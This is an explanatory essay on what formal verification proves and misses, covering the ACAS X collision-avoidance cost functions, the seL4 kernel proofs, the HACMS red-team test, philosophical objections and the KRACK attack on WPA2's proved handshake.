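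Those procedures had to specify whether a pilot should obey TCAS or the controller. In Leveson's list of responsibilities, pilots must both carry out TCAS manoeuvres and follow air traffic control. The designers intended the pilot to act on a TCAS advisory immediately while the co-pilot reported it to the controller by radio, because there was then no practical way to send it to the ground automatically. Until the co-pilot reported the advisory, a controller could easily issue the opposite instruction without knowing it.

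The assumption had already failed in 2001. According to FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance*, the crew of a Japan Airlines 747 also followed a controller instead of TCAS that year, and missed another of the airline's jets by a few metres. The two aircraft were carrying 677 people.

Kochenderfer and colleagues say that the collision would not have happened if TCAS had detected that one crew was not complying and instructed the other to climb instead. The logic did not allow that reversal. Keeping reversals extremely rare is sensible when both crews obey, since a contradictory order may confuse them. But when one crew does the opposite of what TCAS instructed, reversing the other crew's instruction may be the only useful option left. The developers later modified TCAS to handle this situation, though Kochenderfer and colleagues argue that patching individual cases doesn't make the logic robust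 in general.

### Purpose as a set of costs

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory began developing ACAS X, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, for the FAA as a successor to TCAS. Engineers write down how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave and how bad each outcome would be, instead of writing the rules that decide when to warn. A computer then works out the best advice for every situation. The result is a large table of numbers that the aircraft's equipment consults once a second.

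The table is the solution to a Markov decision process. Its states describe the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, and its actions are the possible advisories, including none. The model gives some probability to a wide range of pilot reaction times instead of assuming that every pilot reacts after five seconds. The rewards are all negative, so the designers call them costs. A near mid-air collision has a very large cost, and an advisory has a small one. Reversing an advisory or demanding a steeper climb adds a further cost. The designers have thus replaced "extremely rare" with a number for how bad a reversal is, which does not specify how often one may occur.

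The computer finds the lowest-cost advice by working backwards from the moment of possible collision, when the cost of each state is known. One step earlier, it adds the cost of each action to the average cost of the states that might follow, weighted by their probabilities, and keeps the action with the lowest total. It repeats this for each earlier step. In 2012, the calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and covered more possible flight paths than there are particles in the universe, without listing them individually.

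A small example with invented numbers shows how the alarm cost affects the advice. Suppose another aircraft is descending towards an airliner in level flight and will probably level off above it. The cost function assigns 10,000 to a near-collision and *c* to an alarm. The system can warn now or wait ten seconds.

- If it warns now, the chance of a near-collision falls to 0.1%. The expected cost is *c* + 10.
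- If it waits, there is a 90% chance that the other aircraft levels off and the danger passes.
- In the other 10% of cases, a late warning leaves a 5% chance of a near-collision, for an expected cost of *c* + 500. No warning at all leaves a 50% chance, for an expected cost of 5,000.

Working backwards, we find that the late warning is worth giving if *c* is below 4,500. Waiting with that option open has an expected cost of 0.1 × (*c* + 500), or 0.1*c* + 50. Warning now has a lower expected cost only if *c* + 10 is less than 0.1*c* + 50, which means *c* is below about 44.

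| Alarm cost | Best advice | Chance of an alarm | Chance of a near-collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Warn now | 100% | 0.1% |
| 100 | Wait, and warn only if the other aircraft keeps descending | 10% | 0.5% |
| 5,000 | Never warn | 0% | 5% |

As with the call filter, a proof that each policy is optimal for its cost would not help anyone choose between the rows. An alarm cost of 100 implies that avoiding one near-collision is worth 100 alarms, and somebody has to decide whether that is right.

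The real ACAS X table may also delay its advice for a moment when the other aircraft is at almost the same altitude, until it is clearer which of the two will end up higher. This surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years, because the old logic had no such delay. The delay is reasonable because it can avoid both an unnecessary alarm and a bad instruction that would later need reversing. But no engineer wrote it down as a rule, so the specification contains no statement of it for a pilot to review.

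### Who set the costs

The numbers in the cost function came from repeated expert review, not from asking passengers or pilots how much they dislike alarms. Kochenderfer and colleagues describe a team of experts from several organisations who judged what the table did and asked for changes. The experts could set a target rate for some kind of advisory or make a general recommendation, such as fewer reversals. The developers then adjusted the logic and tested the new version. There were six rounds of this.

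Each version was tested on recordings of more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert. It was also tested on simulated encounters drawn from a statistical model of US airspace, simulations of particular procedures such as parallel landings, and a set of unusually difficult cases. The experts reviewed some encounters individually. In one, TCAS had issued an instruction to descend through the other aircraft's altitude, then reversed it to a climb. ACAS X issued only a "Do not descend" alert, and the crew probably did not intend to descend.

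At first, the developers aimed for fewer collisions and fewer alerts. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson explain in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* that the developers later also tuned the system so that pilots and controllers would find its advice suitable and acceptable. The Flight Safety Foundation compares adjusting ACAS X to tuning a radio with three knobs, one of which is the table of costs.

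This method reverses the usual relation between purpose and specification. The experts recognised good advice when they saw it, and the developers searched for costs that would produce it. During tuning, the cost function was what Turner would call a theory of the experts' wishes, because the developers treated a mismatch as a reason to change the costs. It acquires authority over the equipment only when regulators approve the finished table. The experts' reasons may still be lost, much as they were with the pseudocode, because a later engineer cannot tell from a cost of 100 alone which encounters led the team to choose it.

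In simulation, the tuned version reduced the risk of a near-collision by 47% and the number of alerts by 40% compared with TCAS. (Kochenderfer and colleagues also give the first figure as 54%, but their plotted risks, 0.0480 for ACAS X and 0.0896 for TCAS, fit the lower one.) The largest improvements were in routine encounters, where alerts fell by 56% when the aircraft were meant to pass 500 feet apart vertically and by 78% when they were meant to pass 1,000 feet apart. These reductions matter because most TCAS advisories in the United States occur during normal, safe flying.

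On approaches to parallel runways, however, alerts rose from 7,580 to 10,363. The developers had not included such approaches in the model used for the optimisation, so the computer treated two aircraft flying side by side towards neighbouring runways like any other pair. Changing the alarm cost would have been a poor remedy because it would also have changed the advice in other situations. The costs may have represented the purpose quite well here, but the model lacked information the pilots had, namely that the two aircraft were heading for different runways.

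### Proving when the advice is safe

Simulation can't cover every encounter, so the FAA also sponsored a formal verification by Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and their colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), they worked out from the physics of flight when each advisory is safe, so that they could compare the table with an independent standard rather than try to prove that it minimised its costs.

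Jeannin and colleagues' safety condition is that no near mid-air collision occurs. They define one as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, so each aircraft must stay out of a volume shaped like an ice-hockey puck around the other. Leveson's specification uses the same term for any breach of the minimum separation standards, so proving that no aircraft enters the puck would not establish her version of the requirement.

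The aircraft model reduces the encounter to a vertical position and a horizontal distance, with the other aircraft flying in a straight line at constant speed. In an earlier version by Jeannin and colleagues (2015), the aircraft starts to respond to a typical advisory after five seconds, then accelerates at a quarter of *g* until it reaches the advised vertical rate.

Suppose both aircraft are level at the same altitude, and one is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. To be safe, it must get 100 feet above the other. It stays level for 5 seconds, takes about 3.1 seconds to reach the advised rate, gaining 39 feet, and gains the remaining 61 feet in another 2.4 seconds, for a total of about 10.5 seconds. If the aircraft are closing at 1,000 feet per second, the advice is safe only when they start at least 11,000 feet apart, including the 500-foot radius of the puck.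 The verification derives such conditions for all the advisories and starting speeds.

The main theorem combines discrete decisions with continuous motion. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which reworks the proof, gives its form. Writing *L* for the condition that the current advisory is safe:

(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol

The expression in square brackets is a small program, and the brackets mean "after every possible run of it". In each round, the system either issues a new advisory that passes the test *L* or leaves the old one in place. The pilot then chooses an acceleration that complies with the advisory, and the aircraft move. The star means the round can repeat any number of times. If the first advisory is safe, no run ends in a near-collision.

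The test ?L removes any run in which the system gives unsafe advice, so the theorem applies only to systems that never give such advice. It does not establish whether the real table is one of them. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* checks this by comparing the table's advice with the safe regions. Of about 649 billion states compared, the advice was safe in 97.7%. The other 15.2 billion were counterexamples. In one, the table tells the pilot not to climb, and obeying leads to a collision unless a later advisory corrects the mistake.

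The comparison behind the 2.3% counts every state equally, though many may almost never occur, so the figure is not the chance that ACAS X gives bad advice on a real flight. In its basic form, *L* also requires an advisory to stay safe with no further instructions, whereas ACAS X can change its advice every second. Jeannin and colleagues extended their conditions to allow for later advisories. The counterexamples still gave the developers specific situations to examine, which a percentage from a simulation would not.

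The proof also covers only safety, which is half of the purpose. A system that issued a safe but unnecessary instruction in every encounter would satisfy the theorem, but airlines would refuse to use it. Only the costs and the experts' judgements reflect the aim of avoiding needless alarms.

A model in which the other aircraft flies straight also doesn't represent Überlingen, where the other aircraft was descending on an air traffic controller's orders. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) comes closer to that case by treating the encounter as a game in which the two pilots decide independently. It again uses safe regions, because checking the table directly would involve at least half a trillion cases. A proof of this kind can establish that the advice works against a range of manoeuvres by the other pilot, provided that the pilot who receives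 the advice follows it.

Other researchers have made the proofs easier to produce. The original proof took hundreds of hours of human work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which derives the safe regions from a flight path automatically. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* deals with two versions of *L*, one that is easy to understand because it refers to every future moment and one that is an explicit formula. Once a proof links the two, the safety of a system that uses the explicit formula follows easily from the result for the other version.

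### The neural-network version

A variant for uncrewed aircraft, ACAS Xu, also gives advice to turn left or right. Its table was so large that researchers tried compressing it into neural networks, which give approximately the same advice but use much less memory. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used their Reluplex program to check ten properties of 45 prototype networks. One property was that the network does not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved this property for every network they tested it on, and found counterexamples to some of the other properties.

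The networks became a standard test for verification programs, but each property concerns a single piece of advice. In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran checked what happens when an aircraft follows many pieces of advice in sequence. Even assuming perfect sensors, instant compliance and another aircraft that only flies straight, they found cases in which the prototype networks led to a collision. The properties that Reluplex had proved were true, but together they did not guarantee collision avoidance.

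### What aircraft carry now

The latest TCAS standard, version 7.1, is still the one in service. US and European regulators have acted to permit ACAS X, but AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026) reported in June that no airliner yet used ACAS Xa, the version meant to replace TCAS II. A product manager at ACSS, which makes collision avoidance equipment, told AIN that only completely new aircraft types would have to carry ACAS Xa, so he expected it to arrive between 2035 and 2040. ACSS plans to certify ACAS Xu in 2027 and a helicopter version, ACAS Xr, around 2029.

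The low-altitude collision of an army helicopter and a regional jet near Washington's Reagan National Airport on 29 January 2025, which killed 67 people, has increased the pressure to move faster. The jet's TCAS worked as designed. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* explains that it gave no resolution advisory because the aircraft was below the altitude at which the system stops issuing them. ACAS Xa has a similar limit and would have given none either, according to the FAA's TCAS manager. That limit is a fixed rule, so replacing other rules with costs makes no difference below it.

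The US National Transportation Safety Board simulated the encounter with a developmental ACAS Xr on the helicopter. Its January 2026 presentation, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, reported that this cut the risk of a near-collision by more than half, with the jet's altitude limits unchanged. The board recommended fitting ACAS X to aircraft now required to carry TCAS, and asked the FAA to study whether the limits could safely be lower. On 17 November 2026, leaders of the relevant committees in Congress agreed in principle on a narrower measure, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*. It would require aircraft that already broadcast their position to receive other aircraft's broadcasts too, so that pilots could see nearby traffic. The agreement is not yet law, and the rules for military aircraft are still being negotiated.

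## The seL4 operating-system kernel: what a full proof covers

The proofs about ACAS X cover the advice it gives, but not the computer that delivers it. Every program on such a computer depends on the kernel, the part of the operating system with unrestricted access to the hardware. The kernel divides memory and processor time among the other programs and stops them from interfering with each other. A bug in the kernel can therefore disrupt anything on the machine, not just one program.

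In 2009, a team in Sydney finished a proof that a kernel called seL4 meets its specification. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, far too many for such a proof. seL4 is a microkernel, so file systems, network software and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, count only 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language. Klein, in *Correct OS kernel?*, calls an operating system the obvious place to start for anyone serious about critical systems. Starting there also makes good use of the effort, because every program that runs on the kernel benefits from the same proof. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, doubts that anything less reusable would justify the effort, which grows with the square of the specification's size.

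A program requests a service from the kernel by making a system call. seL4 has six system calls, and five of them work only if the program holds a capability, a token that permits specific uses of a specific object. The sixth, yield, gives up the processor, and the kernel then selects what runs next.

### From the specification to the machine code

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe the kernel at four levels of detail. The choice after a yield looks different at each level. (A thread is a sequence of instructions that the kernel can run or pause.)

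- The *abstract specification* lets the kernel pick any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread, which does nothing.
- The *executable specification* gives the method. The kernel searches its queues from the highest priority to the lowest, takes the first ready thread it finds, and idles only if it finds none.
- The *C code* carries out the same search with pointers, linked lists and tightly packed bits.
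- The *machine code* is the string of numbers that the processor executes.

The team wrote the second level as a Haskell program, which kernel developers could run and test and a tool could translate into the language of the theorem prover Isabelle. Programmers then rewrote the program by hand in C to make it fast.

The proof connects the levels by refinement. As with the brake contracts, the more abstract level must allow everything the more detailed one does. The team defined a relation R between detailed states and abstract ones, then proved that if R(s, σ) holds and the detailed kernel can step from s to s′, the abstract kernel can step from σ to some σ′ with R(s′, σ′). For the yield call, R connects the queues with the set of ready threads. The search switches to a thread only after checking that it is ready, so the thread belongs to the abstract set. If the search finds none, the kernel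 idles, which the abstract level also allows. A second refinement proof connects the C code to the executable specification. Refinement is transitive, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

About 80% of the effort in the first refinement went into invariants, which are conditions that must hold before and after every step. For example, each link in a list must point to the right kind of object. The team proved more than 150 invariants. They took so much effort because a change anywhere in the kernel might break a list that another part relies on.

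The abstract specification does not guarantee that urgent work runs first. Its scheduling rule is so permissive that a kernel could satisfy it by always choosing the idle thread and never running any user's program. The executable specification rules that out, and the C code provably follows it, so the real kernel does run programs in order of priority.

The 2009 proof stopped at the C code and assumed that the compiler translated it correctly. Later, the team used a tool that turns the machine code back into logic, one function at a time, and tries to prove that each function refines its C original. With the compiler's milder optimisation setting, the tool succeeded for every function in the original proof except those that deal directly with hardware. With the stronger setting that the team normally used, it had succeeded for 214 of 266 functions by 2014.

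Another option was to use CompCert, a compiler with its own correctness proof. When the team first tried it, the verified kernel crashed. The instructions for linking the compiled pieces relied on behaviour of the old compiler that the C standard does not guarantee. The fix was easy, but neither the kernel's proof nor the compiler's had covered how the two fitted together.

### What the proof cost and what it found

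Designing and programming the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, including 9 spent on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. It was 200,000 lines long, and Heiser puts the present total at well over a million.

Klein and colleagues give figures for the changes that each stage led to.

| Stage | Faults corrected | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Proof connecting the two specifications | About 250 in the specifications | About 250, to make the proof easier |
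| Student projects and a port to another processor | 16 in the C code | None reported |
| Proof connecting the C code to the executable specification | 144 in the C code | 54 in the code and 44 in the specifications to make the proof easier, and 34 in the specifications to state size limits |

The faults in the C code were mostly typing errors, misreadings of the specification and places that someone had forgotten to update. For example, the interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting, but the code checked for zero in one place. Many of these faults could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. The faults in the specifications were more fundamental, and included missing checks on user input and wrong assumptions about what would be true during an operation.

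All these faults were found because two descriptions disagreed. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic might rightly object that the code now has precisely the bugs of its specification. They reply that the abstract specification uses simpler concepts and is a third the length of the C code when both are in the same notation. That makes mistakes easier to find, but someone still has to look for them. They later answered the objection by proving that the specification has properties users would recognise as things they want.

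### Integrity and confidentiality

Suppose a drone has one program that handles the camera and another that flies the aircraft. The owner cares whether a hacked camera program can interfere with the flying, not how scheduling queues work. The relevant property is integrity, which means that no program can change anything without authorisation.

The formal statement represents a security policy as a graph. Each program, together with its memory, gets a label, and arrows between labels show what each program may read or write and where it may send messages. The theorem shows that if no program currently has more authority than the policy gives it, the kernel's next step can change only what the policy lets the running program change. A companion theorem, authority confinement, shows that the program gains no authority beyond the policy during that step, so the first theorem also applies to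 the next step. If there is no arrow from the camera to the flight program's private memory, the camera's code can't alter that memory, whatever the code does.

Confidentiality, which means that no program can read what it has no right to read, is harder to state because reading data doesn't change it. The team therefore compares two runs. For example, two states of the drone might look identical to the camera program but contain different encryption keys in the flight program's memory. If the flight program isn't allowed to send information to the camera program, the two states must still look identical to the camera program after the kernel's next step. If they don't, information about the key has reached the camera program.

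Refinement does not automatically preserve this kind of secrecy. Suppose a specification allows the kernel to set some visible bit to either 0 or 1. An implementation that sets it to the first bit of a secret key satisfies the specification but leaks that bit. The team had to remove all such visible choices from the abstract specification, then repair the earlier proofs. It also replaced the scheduler, because which program the original ran next could depend on what other programs were doing. The new scheduler gives groups of programs turns in a fixed order. Proving integrity and authority confinement took 7.4 person-months in total, and proving confidentiality took 40.7.

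The original scheduler was correct by the 2009 specification, and nobody had found a bug in it, but it became inadequate when the team specified another property that users want. The work also revealed that information could pass between programs in ways that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. In most cases the team restricted how people may configure the kernel rather than changing the code.

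Those restrictions are now assumptions of the theorems. For both properties, the system must start in a state that matches the policy. The team wrote a program that sets this up from a formal description, and by 2014 had proved its design correct but not its C code. Devices that write to memory without going through the processor must be absent or under control. Confidentiality needs more:

- All interrupts except the timer's are off, so device drivers have to keep checking whether anything has happened.
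- No group of programs can destroy a resource that it shares with another group.
- Programs have no sources of information except the ones in the model.

The last assumption is false, as seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* acknowledges. A program with an accurate clock may detect that memory responds more slowly after another program has been busy, which can reveal something about what that other program was doing. The theorem still rules out leaks through the kernel's stored data, but an owner who wants the key to stay secret wants it kept from programs with clocks too.

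### What lies outside the proof

The project's list of assumptions is short enough to check by hand, which is one benefit of having a proof. The team assumes that about 340 lines of ARM assembly code and the 1,200 lines that start the kernel are correct. They also assume that the processor works as its makers describe and that the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly.

The hardware assumption failed on one development board. In the formal model, a device never sends interrupts after the kernel has switched them off, but this board frequently did. An engineer who trusted the model would have deleted the code that handled such interrupts, because the proof implied it could never run. Klein and colleagues observe that the model is easy to amend to include the fault, but the need to amend it became clear only on a real board.

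The correctness proof also does not cover how long anything takes, only that every system call eventually finishes, so the team analysed timing separately. The first analysis gave worst-case delays of around a second, too long for controlling an aircraft. After some redesign, the guaranteed maximum wait for an urgent interrupt fell to 481 microseconds, and the longest wait the team observed was 95 microseconds. The guaranteed maximum is short enough for many real-time systems, though not all. Part of the redesign was a new way of managing the scheduling queues, and reproving the kernel after that change alone took nine person-months.

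In March 2026, Heiser reported that the proofs still covered only one processor core. A version for systems that mix urgent and less urgent tasks, which lets engineers limit each task's processor time, was unverified. He expected its proof in 2027 and the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors by mid-2026. According to the seL4 website, the properties proved still differ between platforms and configurations. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists work on multi-core systems, on preventing leaks through timing, and on a model of the hardware that translates memory addresses.

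The Chinese carmaker NIO has used seL4 in mass-produced electric cars since 2024, and Heiser reports that the kernel also runs in national security systems. He calls it "the assembly language of OSes" because it has no file system, networking or device drivers. Anyone who builds a product on seL4 has to supply these, and the kernel's proof does not show that they work.

### Attacks on a helicopter

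DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried this kind of isolation in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. One of the programme's aircraft was Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers moved the helicopter's mission computer onto seL4 and put less trustworthy software, such as the camera's, into separate compartments.

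DARPA then hired professional attackers, known as a red team. They began with full control of the compartment that ran the camera, which was far more access than a real intruder could expect, but failed to reach the flight-critical software in the six weeks they had. In February 2017, Little Bird flew a mission over Arizona while under attack from its own camera software and from a virus on a USB stick. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter kept to its course and the safety pilot never touched the controls. At the 2021 DEF CON conference, DARPA invited hackers to try to steal a drone, and Heiser reports that nobody compromised its seL4-based system.

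The camera test is good evidence because it closely matches the integrity theorem, which predicts that a program without authority over the flight software can't affect it, whatever the program does. Skilled people tried to make one do so and failed. The test is weaker evidence of how much the proof contributed, since the HACMS engineers also rewrote other software and redesigned the system. An unverified kernel with the same compartments might also have survived the six weeks. The red team was also testing whether outsiders could disrupt the flight, not how well the autopilot flew.

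### Two objections to proving programs correct

Long before seL4, James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that proofs of this kind cannot establish all that is claimed for them. He distinguished a program as an abstract structure from a program as something that makes a physical machine behave in a certain way. Mathematicians can prove things about the first because they define the abstract machine it runs on. Claims about the second concern physical hardware, so only experience can support them, and they might always turn out to be false. Klein's remark that "programs are just mathematics in the end" is the sort of statement Fetzer was objecting to.

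In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Brian Cantwell Smith argued that a correctness proof relates a program to a model of the world, and that no proof covers the relation between the model and the world. His example was a US radar station in Greenland that reported a massive Soviet missile attack in October 1960 when it detected the moon rising. The software could have matched its specification perfectly and still raised the alarm, because the system's designers had not allowed for the moon. Smith thought computer scientists should drop the word "correctness" and speak of relative consistency.

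Peter Ladkin, who analysed the A320's braking manual, answered Fetzer with a counterexample. The specification ¬(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)) is true whatever P and x are. Every possible behaviour satisfies it, so anyone can prove with certainty that Ladkin's fridge does. This refutes Fetzer's claim if he means that nobody can ever prove a physical system correct.

The logic is sound, but the fridge passes only because the specification places no requirements on it. Ladkin accepts that the example is trivial and says the useful question is which specifications allow this kind of certainty. He suggests that mathematical software, such as a program for greatest common divisors, might qualify. That seems doubtful, because the program still needs a working chip to produce the right number. He is more helpful on what people expect of a system, which he calls its supposed use. In a view close to Smith's, he says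 that people may discover some of these expectations only in hindsight, such as when an aircraft crashes and everyone agrees that it shouldn't have.

Other replies accept Fetzer's premise but deny that it seriously undermines program verification. The logician Jon Barwise pointed out that all applied mathematics works on models, and people still calculate the loads on bridges. Avra Cohn, who verified part of a military microprocessor called Viper, agreed that logic can't be applied directly to a device. She added that it can't be applied to an intention either, only to a description of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Duncan (2017) the view that the program is the chip's specification. A wrong answer from a faulty chip then doesn't count against the program, although the machine's owner still has a wrong answer.

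The seL4 project concedes Fetzer's main point. Its page on assumptions warns that the proof's predictions no longer apply if the hardware is faulty or a cosmic ray changes a bit of memory. But Fetzer's argument applies equally to a program with 144 bugs and to the same program with those bugs fixed, so it gives no reason to think the proof was a poor use of 20 person-years.

Smith's objection is the more useful one for an engineer because it points to particular places where a model might be wrong. The interrupts that should never have arrived and the clocks that the confidentiality theorem ignores are smaller examples of the problem he illustrates with the moon. His argument applies to the statement of what users want as well as to the model of the hardware. Klein and colleagues say that formal proof can never fully establish that they built the right system, because "the right system" is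 not a formal concept. Integrity and confidentiality narrow the gap between the formal statement and what an owner wants, since she can understand these properties and say whether they are what she wants.

### Looking for bugs in verified software

If the objections are right about where proofs are weak, most bugs found in verified software should be in the parts the proofs don't cover or the assumptions they don't check. Two groups of researchers have looked for bugs in such software.

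In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including some in the widely used compilers GCC and LLVM. They also tested CompCert, the compiler that later crashed seL4, and found six cases in which it silently produced wrong code. All six were in the front end, which CompCert's proof did not then cover.

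Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The compiler could therefore produce an instruction that does not exist. The next tool in the chain rejected it, so no wrong program resulted. Partly in response to these bug reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of the front end. After that, testing that used about six years of processor time found no wrong code from CompCert, the only compiler in the study with that result.

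Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, in which several computers cooperate over a network. By reading and testing the code, they found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the layer that connects the verified code to the operating system and the network. In one of these, unverified code for encoding messages let a client insert extra commands into a request. Another three bugs were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The researchers found none in the protocols that keep the computers in agreement, which are hard to get right and were the main subject of the proofs.

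The two totals are weak evidence of which software was better, because one group tested at random on a huge scale and the other targeted the assumptions. The bugs' locations are more informative, because in both studies they were in unverified code, descriptions of the surroundings, specifications or the verification tools themselves, which fits Smith's account well. Neither study found the verified algorithms doing something that their proofs ruled out, except where an assumption had failed.

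Mistakes in specifications are probably harder to find than these counts suggest. Csmith could detect a wrong answer only when other compilers gave a different one, so it would have missed an error that all of them shared. Fonseca and colleagues had to read each specification and decide what a user would expect. They could not have used an automatic comparison to find a needed behaviour that a specification left out. Researchers had left out one such behaviour from the properties they proved about Wi-Fi's security handshake.

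## The Wi-Fi handshake: proved secure, then broken

Anyone near a Wi-Fi router can pick up the radio signals between it and a laptop. WPA2 (Wi-Fi Protected Access 2) encrypts these signals so that eavesdroppers can't read them. The standards body IEEE ratified the design, known as 802.11i, in June 2004, and a group at Stanford University published a proof of its main security properties in 2005. In 2017, two researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium showed that an attacker could still read the traffic. Their attack did not contradict what the Stanford group had proved about the laptop's key.

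### What the handshake is for

The laptop and the router start with a shared secret, which may simply be the Wi-Fi password. They use it to make a fresh key for each connection, in an exchange called the four-way handshake. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, describe an ideal run:

1. The router sends the laptop a random number.
2. The laptop picks a random number of its own and derives the key from both numbers and the shared secret. It sends its number to the router, with a code that it computes using the key.
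3. The router derives the same key and checks the code. It replies with a code of its own and a second key, which protects broadcasts to every device on the network.
4. The laptop checks the router's code, installs both keys and sends a confirmation. When the confirmation arrives, the router installs the laptop's key too.

The derivation in steps 2 and 3 is:

key = KDF(shared secret, router's number, laptop's number)

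KDF, a key derivation function, mixes its inputs so thoroughly that an eavesdropper who records both random numbers can't calculate the key without knowing or guessing the secret. The codes show each device that the other has the same key, and therefore knows the secret, without either device sending the secret.

Deriving a key and installing it are separate steps. A device has the key once it derives it, but starts encrypting with it only after installing it.

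*Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017), a conference talk, gives the handshake's purposes as letting the devices authenticate each other and agree on a fresh key. The slides that Medinger and colleagues made for the 2020 paper describe WPA2 as a whole. They give its purpose as secret communication over wireless networks, and treat the keys as a means to that.

### What the Stanford group proved

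*A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) proves each part of the protocol separately and then combines the proofs. It uses Protocol Composition Logic, whose statements have the form θ [P]ₓ φ, meaning that if θ is true before device X carries out the steps P, φ is true afterwards. Stanford Security Lab's *Protocol Composition Logic (PCL)* lists authentication and secrecy as the results for 802.11i.

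In simplified form, let X be a router that has completed the handshake, apparently with laptop Y. Let θ be the condition that only X and Y know the shared secret and that both follow the protocol. The two properties are then:

- *Secrecy:* θ [router's steps]ₓ ∀Z (Has(Z, key) → Z = X ∨ Z = Y)
- *Authentication:* θ [router's steps]ₓ Send(X, m₁) < Receive(Y, m₁) < Send(Y, m₂) < … < Receive(X, m₄)

In words, only the router and the laptop have the key, and the laptop took part, with both devices sending and receiving the same four messages in the right order. These properties hold even if an attacker tampers with or replays messages. He and colleagues also report that their proof covers various strategies for recovering from failures.

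The encryption itself had separate proofs. It numbers packets in sequence and is highly secure as long as no number repeats with the same key. He and Mitchell (2005), in *Security Analysis and Improvements for IEEE 802.11i*, examined this part of the standard assuming that the devices already shared a fresh key. They noted that the packet number restarts at one for each fresh key and that, at 48 bits, it was long enough that reuse was not a concern. At 100,000 packets a second, the counter would take about 89 years to run out.

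Confidence in WPA2 was therefore high. In *KRACKing WPA2 by Forcing Nonce Reuse*, Vanhoef (2017) recalls that someone asked at his PhD defence in July 2016 whether WPA2 was really secure. It seemed to be, because nobody had published an attack in 14 years and there was a security proof. In March 2017, *A Modular Security Analysis of EAP and IEEE 802.11* (Brzuska and Jacobsen, 2017) added another security analysis using a different method.

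### Installing the same key again

Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published their attack in October 2017. According to Vanhoef's talk, it began with the question of what happens if some networking code calls its key-setting function again.

Because radio messages often get lost, the router sends message 3 again if it doesn't receive the laptop's confirmation. A laptop that has already installed the key then installs it again, which resets the packet number to its starting value. The next packets reuse numbers that the laptop has already used with that key. An attacker positioned between the two devices can cause this by blocking the confirmation.

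Reuse matters because the encryption turns the key and the packet number into a string of random-looking bits, the keystream, and combines it with the packet. Writing ⊕ for an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match, two packets p₁ and p₂ with the same number *n* become:

c₁ = p₁ ⊕ keystream(key, n)  and  c₂ = p₂ ⊕ keystream(key, n)

The attacker can XOR the two encrypted packets to get c₁ ⊕ c₂ = p₁ ⊕ p₂, because the keystream cancels. If p₁ is predictable, the attacker can work out p₂ without learning the key.

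Reuse also lets the attacker replay packets and, with the newest of WPA2's three encryption methods, forge them in both directions. Phones running Android 6 were worse off because they responded to the repeated message by installing an all-zero key, as the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017).

### Why the proved properties still held

The secrecy property requires that the attacker not have the key that the phone and router agreed on. It held even for Android 6, because that key was still secret, although the phone had stopped using it. Authentication also held, since the repeated message came from the router and both devices had correctly identified each other.

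The purpose needed one more condition. Let Secret mean that only the two devices have the key, NoRepeat that they never use a packet number twice with the same key, and Private that nobody else can read the traffic. The handshake proof established Secret. The encryption proofs established, roughly:

Secret ∧ NoRepeat → Private

Nobody had proved NoRepeat. In terms of the aircraft-brake contracts, the encryption assumed both Secret and NoRepeat, but the handshake guaranteed only Secret, so an environment check would have failed. Green similarly says that people had looked closely at the handshake and at the encryption, but apparently not at the two connected.

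The Stanford group's logic has theorems for building the proof of a large protocol from proofs of smaller ones. The 2005 paper used them to combine some parts, but not the encryption or the installation of a key.

Cremers and colleagues identify three simplifications in the 2005 model, any one of which would have hidden the original attack. The model left out the properties of the encryption. It represented each handshake as a fixed sequence of steps, with no way to go back and receive message 3 again. It included only the counter for the group key, which protects broadcasts. The proof assumed that this counter always increases, which Cremers and colleagues say is not true of devices that follow the standard. The 2005 results about the group key therefore rest on a false assumption, while the results about the laptop's own key were true but too narrow.

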